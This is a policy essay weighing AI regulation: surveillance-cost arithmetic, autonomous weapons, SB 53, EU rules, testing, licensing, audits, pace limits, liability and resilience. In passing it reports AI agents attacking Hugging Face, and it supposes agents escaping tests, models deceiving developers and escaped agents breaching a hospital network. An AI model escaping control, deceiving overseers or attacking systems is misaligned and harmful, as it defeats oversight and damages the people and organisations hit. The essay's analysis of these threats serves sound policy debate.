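Patel's estimate that AI could watch every camera in America for about $30 billion a year is easy to check. One frame every ten seconds is 8,640 frames a day, or about 3.15 million a year. At 1,000 tokens a frame and 10 cents per million tokens:

Cost per camera = 3,153,600 × 1,000 × $0.10 ÷ 1,000,000 = about $315 a year

Cost of 100 million cameras = $315 × 100,000,000 = about $31.5 billion a year

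His arithmetic is right. The answer depends heavily on how closely the government wants to watch:

| Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| One frame a minute | $5.3 billion |
| One frame every ten seconds (Patel) | $31.5 billion |
| The same, plus a 50-token note on each frame at 40 cents per million tokens | $37.8 billion |
| One frame a second | $315 billion |

These figures leave out the cost of getting the pictures. Most cameras belong to shops, offices and householders, and many aren't connected to anything the government can reach. Describing a frame also doesn't identify the people in it. But $31.5 billion is only about a third of what the United States spends on intelligence each year, and the price is falling. Even if it fell only threefold a year, rather than the tenfold Patel expects, the same job would cost about $390 million after four years. The expense won't prevent this for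 long, so Patel is right that protection has to come from law and custom.

There is more law now than he suggests. He says Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a company, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that the police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's phone location records. The bigger gap, which Amodei complained about, is that agencies can buy such records. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close that gap in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it in that Congress. The computer-crime law doesn't help either, because it exempts lawfully authorised police and intelligence work.

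Officials can also interpret a limit so loosely that it no longer restricts them. The Patriot Act let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. As Patel recounts, the National Security Agency decided that this covered Americans' phone records in bulk, because some might prove useful later, and a secret court agreed. The limit was enforced only after Edward Snowden, a contractor, broke the law to reveal the programme in 2013. An appeals court then ruled that the programme had never been legal, and Congress ended it in 2015.

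A ban on mass surveillance needs to be at least as precise as a ban on hacking. It might forbid any agency to use AI to follow or profile people across cameras or purchased records without a warrant for a named person, place and period. The ban should describe what the system does and avoid the word "surveillance", so that an agency can't escape it by calling the work something else. The system would have to keep logs that an inspector outside the agency could read. Courts would refuse to hear evidence from illegal searches, and officials who broke the rules on purpose could lose their jobs or go to prison.

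People would also need a way to sue. A few months before Snowden's disclosures, the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to another surveillance programme because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that anyone had listened to them. The programme was secret, so they had no way to prove it. A new law could let people sue if they could show that a system probably covered them, but constitutional limits on who may sue would still apply.

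The Cato Institute argues that limits on government abuse must matter as much as limits on AI itself. The EU's AI Act sets some limits on governments. Under Article 5, police may scan faces live in public only for a few listed reasons, such as finding a kidnapped child or stopping an imminent terrorist attack, and they normally need prior approval from a judge or independent authority. But the Act does not cover military or national security uses, which leaves out the agencies with the strongest motive to watch everyone. Each country also decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies.

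### Autonomous weapons

Governments have occasionally banned one military use of a technology without banning the technology itself. In 1995 they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but armies still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The ban came before any army had used such weapons widely, and governments have largely complied with it. They also gave up little by accepting it, since blinding enemy soldiers rarely decides a battle.

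Autonomous weapons could be very useful, so armies will be reluctant to give them up. Governments have discussed limits on them in Geneva since 2014, under rules that let any country block an agreement. American policy does not forbid these weapons. A Pentagon directive, last revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but leaves open what level is appropriate. A defence secretary can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

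A statute could forbid the armed forces to let a machine select and attack a person unless a named officer had approved that attack, and make the officer answerable for it. It would have to exempt some defensive systems, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles, because a person can't react fast enough. Congress could enforce such a law at home through inspections, the records of each strike and its control of military budgets.

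An agreement between countries would be much harder to check. An inspector can see whether a laser is powerful enough to blind someone, but a drone that waits for an officer's approval can look identical to one that doesn't. The only difference may be a software setting that the owner could change after the inspection.

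## What would end-use bans miss, and what could cover it?

Criminal law prevents harm mainly by threatening to punish people afterwards. That works best when the offender fears prison and acts deliberately, and when the victims can recover. Dwarkesh Patel's plan to ban harmful uses of AI depends on these conditions, which often don't hold for the dangers that make people compare AI to nuclear weapons.

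### Four gaps

An attacker who expects to die has no reason to fear punishment, and a hacker who works for a foreign government has little. Others expect to escape it. In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. The FBI took nearly seven years to prepare a case against Bruce Ivins, an army scientist, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Using anthrax as a weapon was already a serious crime, and a longer sentence would hardly have deterred a sender who thought nobody could trace the letters.

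Some harm is too large to put right. A court can order a fraudster to repay a bank, but nobody can compensate the victims of an epidemic that kills a million people. Waiting for a disaster before acting is therefore far more dangerous with engineered viruses than it was with steamboats, which Congress regulated after many had exploded.

A ban also does little about harm that nobody intended, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Accidents like this may become more common as people give agents longer tasks and watch them less.

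End-use bans would also miss harm that occurs before anyone uses a model. While a developer is still training or testing a model, agents can escape from the test, a spy can copy the weights, or the company can have the model start building its successor. Biologists have faced the same problem. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England, caught the virus and died. A ban on attacking people with smallpox could not have prevented her death, but a better-run laboratory might have.

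### How much a few attackers could matter

A ban could deter nearly everyone and still leave enough attackers to be dangerous. The numbers below are an illustration, not an estimate.

Suppose 1.2 billion people use AI models and one in ten million of them wants to carry out a mass attack:

People who want an attack = 1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 120

Suppose each of them has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year without AI, and that AI raises this to 1%:

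Expected attacks without AI = 120 × 0.001 = 0.12 a year

Expected attacks with AI = 120 × 0.01 = 1.2 a year

That is the difference between one attack every eight years or so and more than one a year. The tenfold rise comes entirely from the assumption that AI makes each person ten times as likely to succeed. The number of users and the share who want an attack don't affect that ratio, but they determine whether attacks are rare or frequent. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

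| Assumption | Attacks a year without AI | Attacks a year with AI |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Only one user in 100 million wants an attack | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, not ten times | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Fear of prison deters half of the 120 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| The model refuses to help nine in ten of them | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Checks on laboratory supplies stop nine attempts in ten | 0.012 | 0.12 |

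Hong and colleagues estimated the figure of 1.4 for typical laboratory tasks in their 2025 trial, which was too small to rule out the possibility of no benefit. Nobody has measured the effect on a real attack.

The calculation also treats all 120 people as equally capable. Suppose instead that six trained biologists, each with a 2% chance, account for all the original risk, and that AI helps only the other 114, raising their chances from almost nothing to 0.1%. Expected attacks would then roughly double rather than rise tenfold. If AI mostly helps the six, the outlook is worse, and vetting users might not help much because trained biologists are the most likely to pass.

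Under these assumptions, a ban that deters half the attackers is well worth having, but it still leaves five times as many attacks as there were with neither AI nor the ban. Something else will have to stop the remaining attackers.

### What the law already requires of developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers rather than users. It applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model before releasing it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also summarise for the state the risks from models they use only internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

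*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, explains that legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people unprotected. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, to inform later laws.

SB 53 only partly covers two of the gaps, accidents and harm before release. Developers must report a loss of control only if it injures or kills someone. July's attack on Hugging Face might therefore not have been reportable, unless it fell under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers. Ziosi says that California needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The law doesn't let the state block a model, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies subject to all of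 its duties.

A company can also follow such a law without changing much. Zvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another as its actual policy. That may be harmless, but it shows how easily a required document can become a formality.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

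The European Union's rules are stricter. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can order a company to withdraw a model, or fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a model that a company keeps for its own research may fall outside the Act.

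### Testing before release

Testing could help most with attackers whom the law can't deter, because it can reveal a dangerous ability before they can use it. Testers need to know what the model can do with its safeguards off and how hard it is to get round them. If a company plans to publish the weights, what the model can do without safeguards matters much more, because users can remove them.

Amodei proposed in June 2026 that outside testers examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from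 AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. The government would review the thresholds at least once a year, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time.

Amodei's model for this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The FAA is a good precedent for making a company prove its product safe before selling it, but it let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A testing agency needs enough staff of its own to notice what a company leaves out.

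Tests cost money, delay useful models, and miss abilities that nobody thought to look for. Tests run only before release also come too late to prevent accidents during training. Any agency with the power to stop a release can abuse it.

### Who gets to block a model?

Patel worries that officials can stretch vague terms. If the law lets a government ban models that pose an "autonomy risk", a despot could apply the term to a model that refuses to help him spy on his opponents. If it covers "manipulation", he could use it against a model that criticises his policies. Patel thinks a government that wants to abuse AI should not get a ready-made system for deciding which models may exist. There is precedent for his worry about vague terms, since the National Security Agency once read "relevant" as covering nearly every American's phone records.

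Congress could answer much of the Cato Institute's complaint about the June export controls by passing a law that sets out when a president may withdraw a model. The law would list a narrow set of dangers, require published evidence and provide a right of appeal. Without such a law, presidents would keep the discretion that Cato dislikes.

Anthropic's October draft bill shows how far such limits could go. Its threshold, which Spencer Ackerman attacked, is 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, it would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department could act only if it persuaded a federal judge in Washington. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI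 bill would let Washington block?*, no other department or official could suspend a model.

This is a serious answer to Patel and Cato. A president who disliked a model's opinions would have to convince a judge that the model was about to cause a catastrophe, and the June order would probably have needed a judge's approval too. But the draft may protect companies better than it protects the public. In the illustration above, AI raises the expected number of attacks from 0.12 to 1.2 a year, but nobody could say who would attack or when. A judge might reasonably decide that no particular attack was "imminent" and allow the release. Congress could fix this by letting the judge act on a large increase in risk, though officials would then have more room to exaggerate.

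The draft bill would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. This fits poorly with what Amodei wrote on 30 November, that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and states should be free to go further in most areas. Judging his proposals therefore requires reading the bill as well as the essay.

Congress has other options. The News International reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt dangerous models. It also reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks.

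### Licensing and regulatory capture

A licensing law would require a company to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. No American law requires this, although the June export controls had a similar effect for a few weeks. Licensing could cover the period before release better than testing alone, because the regulator could require companies to guard model weights and use secure test environments from the start. The regulator could also require insurance.

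Anthropic compares regulating advanced AI to regulating nuclear energy, by which it means licensed power stations, not state-owned warheads. Amodei wrote in June that the most powerful systems might eventually look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" than aircraft and need tougher rules, but he thought it was too early to write those rules.

Nuclear licensing can take years. The companies that built two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia applied for their licence in 2008 and got it in 2012. If the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double 13 times in four years. An AI regulator could avoid much of this delay by licensing the company and its security, as regulators do with banks, and testing each model separately.

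David Sacks thinks rules of this kind mainly benefit the companies that ask for them. In October 2025, when he was the White House's chief adviser on AI, he accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture means an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay. In an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, he says big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses making small custom models can't.

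The economics behind this is sound. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. Albergotti thinks Clark and Amodei sincerely fear the technology, and he is probably right, but a rule can protect its supporters from competition whatever their motives. British cotton manufacturers once defended the ban on exporting machinery because it held back their foreign rivals.

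Anthropic's framework sets thresholds that exempt smaller developers, which answers part of the charge. A start-up that earned $50 million and spent $100 million on research would be exempt, so at first the rules would burden Anthropic more than its smaller rivals. Sacks's point about custom models would apply only if Congress set the thresholds much lower. But Axios notes that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and strip of their protections. Exempting small developers protects competition but leaves a security gap that will grow as training becomes cheaper.

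Large companies could also influence the regulator after the law passes, by helping to choose the tests or hiring its staff. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That is unfair to Amodei's June essay, which asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but proposals like this do usually describe the regulator's powers in more detail than the limits on them.

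### Audits and evaluators inside the companies

An audit checks whether a company does what it claims. It is the most direct way to find a badly sealed test environment or an unguarded copy of the weights, so it helps with accidents and with harm before release. It does little to stop attackers who download a model after its developer has passed every audit.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it isn't legally binding and sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued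 that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Zvi calls this an excellent commitment but thinks the companies have not fully kept it, because they want to protect their trade secrets. When METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic removed part of the analysis before publication, and an evaluator that depends on a company for access can't easily insist on keeping such material in.

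Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. But a strict evaluator still may not get hired again. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factory owners had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

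Judging an AI model is harder than counting smoke particles, so the gain might be smaller for AI. But the reform would cost little, and Congress could have the Commerce Department assign the evaluators. Random assignment would also help prevent officials from sending hostile evaluators to companies they dislike.

### Limits on the pace of development

None of these tools would necessarily stop a company from building a better model with a new one that nobody outside the company had tested. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a law aimed partly at this danger. Its five elements would be risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a rule tying progress in AI to progress in safety. The risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible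 nor desirable, partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first.

Under the speed limit, a more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help develop its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a reactor (Freedom Bunker).

Suppose AI research became so fast that a model could build its successor in a day. If every model had to wait 90 days before it could help, there could be only one generation every 91 days, or about four a year. A 60-day wait would allow about six. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait, which exempts safety research and would allow about 24. The proposed law would therefore be a real limit if self-improvement took off, and a much tighter one than Anthropic's rule, but neither limits how much better each generation can be.

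Enforcement would be difficult because an inspector would have to know which model wrote which piece of research code. An evaluator inside the company might be able to find out, but an outside evaluator almost certainly couldn't.

Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, but its rivals don't have to wait. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei wants a law because he thinks only a law can make every company comply, and this is also the best reply to people who ask why he doesn't slow down alone.

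OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Developers would also have to show that their precautions were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

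To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Before each token, the model gives a probability to everything that might come next, and the score depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did:

Perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of those probabilities)

If a model gave the right token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A better model has a lower perplexity.

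Outsiders can check a perplexity score, which partly answers Patel's complaint about vague terms. But companies would have to measure it on the same text and adjust for differences in how their models divide that text into tokens. More importantly, training on hacking tasks can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A limit based on perplexity alone would miss that improvement, and would give a developer close to the limit a reason to improve its model in ways the score doesn't measure.

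Some politicians think both companies ask for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied to Amodei that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). Sanders has proposed 20-year prison terms for developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. A ban would fully close the gap before release if everyone obeyed it, but Congress would still have to define "too powerful".

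Others think governments should stay out of it. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) recalls that OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of fake news and spam. The model now looks primitive and did no great damage. That is a fair reason to ask for evidence with each new warning, but the evidence is much stronger now than in 2019, because today's models have broken into real companies' systems.

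Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Democrats take control of both houses in January. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) says they could push a bill through, though the White House might not welcome it.

### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent accidents that no regulator has thought of. It applies even when no one intended harm, and it can cover accidents both during testing and after release.

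It works badly when the harm is greater than everything the company owns. Imagine a developer worth $50 billion that runs a risk of one in a thousand of causing $1 trillion in damage:

Expected harm = $1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion

Most the developer can expect to pay = $50 billion ÷ 1,000 = $50 million

Removing this risk would be worth up to $1 billion to society, but the developer has a financial reason to spend only up to $50 million on it. Compulsory insurance narrows the gap, because the insurer will want to see good precautions. Operators of American nuclear power stations must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together would provide about $16 billion after an accident. In return, the law caps the operators' liability, so the public bears the risk of any damage above the cap.

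Amodei wants companies to be liable only when they fail to take reasonable care, though following every safety rule would not by itself protect them. Under *Rylands v Fletcher*, even a careful owner has to pay. The difference matters most for escaped agents. If a company took every precaution known at the time and its agents still escaped from a test and broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to pay for the damage under Amodei's rule. The stricter rule seems fairer here, because the company chose to run the test and can spread the cost over its customers.

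Victims would bring the lawsuits and courts would decide them, which would leave a president little power to abuse. A rich company could still use lawsuits to wear down a small one, and volunteers who publish free software can't afford to defend themselves. Lawsuits are also slow, and an attacker who downloads an open-weight model may leave no evidence of which model they used.

### Resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think so much attention to AI companies is a mistake. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, which means society's ability to block, withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Hospitals, schools and power companies would get help to find and fix flaws in their software, and experts would get rewards for reporting flaws. Companies that make DNA to order would screen requests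 for dangerous sequences, and governments would track access to dangerous materials.

These measures work even if the attacker uses an open-weight model, a foreign one or no AI at all. Securing hospital networks also makes them harder for escaped agents to break into. Resilience is therefore the only tool that helps with all four gaps, although it can only make the largest disasters less likely or less severe.

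Restrictions on AI companies do badly on Kapoor and Narayanan's tests for extraordinary intervention, because they burden the makers of a tool for what criminals might do with it and can bypass normal lawmaking. If cheaper training methods made the restrictions useless, a society that had neglected its defences would suffer more.

This argument is strongest against restrictions on what the public may use. It is much weaker against rules for training and testing, because a developer whose agents attack another company is responsible for the harm, so a law requiring it to secure its tests doesn't burden an innocent toolmaker. If Congress passed a testing law, that would also be normal lawmaking. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves rank voluntary pre-release testing low on their scale of extraordinary measures and say it could give defenders time to prepare.

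Amodei is most doubtful about biology, where he thinks attackers have a strong advantage and the harm could be much greater than in hacking. Software companies can send out a fix in hours, but it takes months to develop, make and distribute a vaccine. Screening DNA orders would help only if nearly every supplier did it, because an attacker needs just one that doesn't.

Resilience also requires governments to be good at work they have neglected. Kapoor and Narayanan say they neglect it because resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with one order. This explains why governments turn to restrictions. But it is also a reason not to rely on resilience alone, because a government that can't organise tests at half a dozen AI companies will struggle to secure thousands of hospitals.

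Taxpayers, hospitals and suppliers would bear most of the cost. A system that records who buys laboratory equipment could also be abused, since it is a small surveillance system and the police may want to use it for other purposes. A government would still learn far less about its citizens from it than from a record of everything they ask an AI model.

Governments can invest in resilience and also set rules for developers. Anthropic's June framework includes both, with public investment in defences against biological and cyber attacks. Testing a model before release gives a hospital a few months' warning, which is useful only if the hospital has the staff and money to make repairs in that time.
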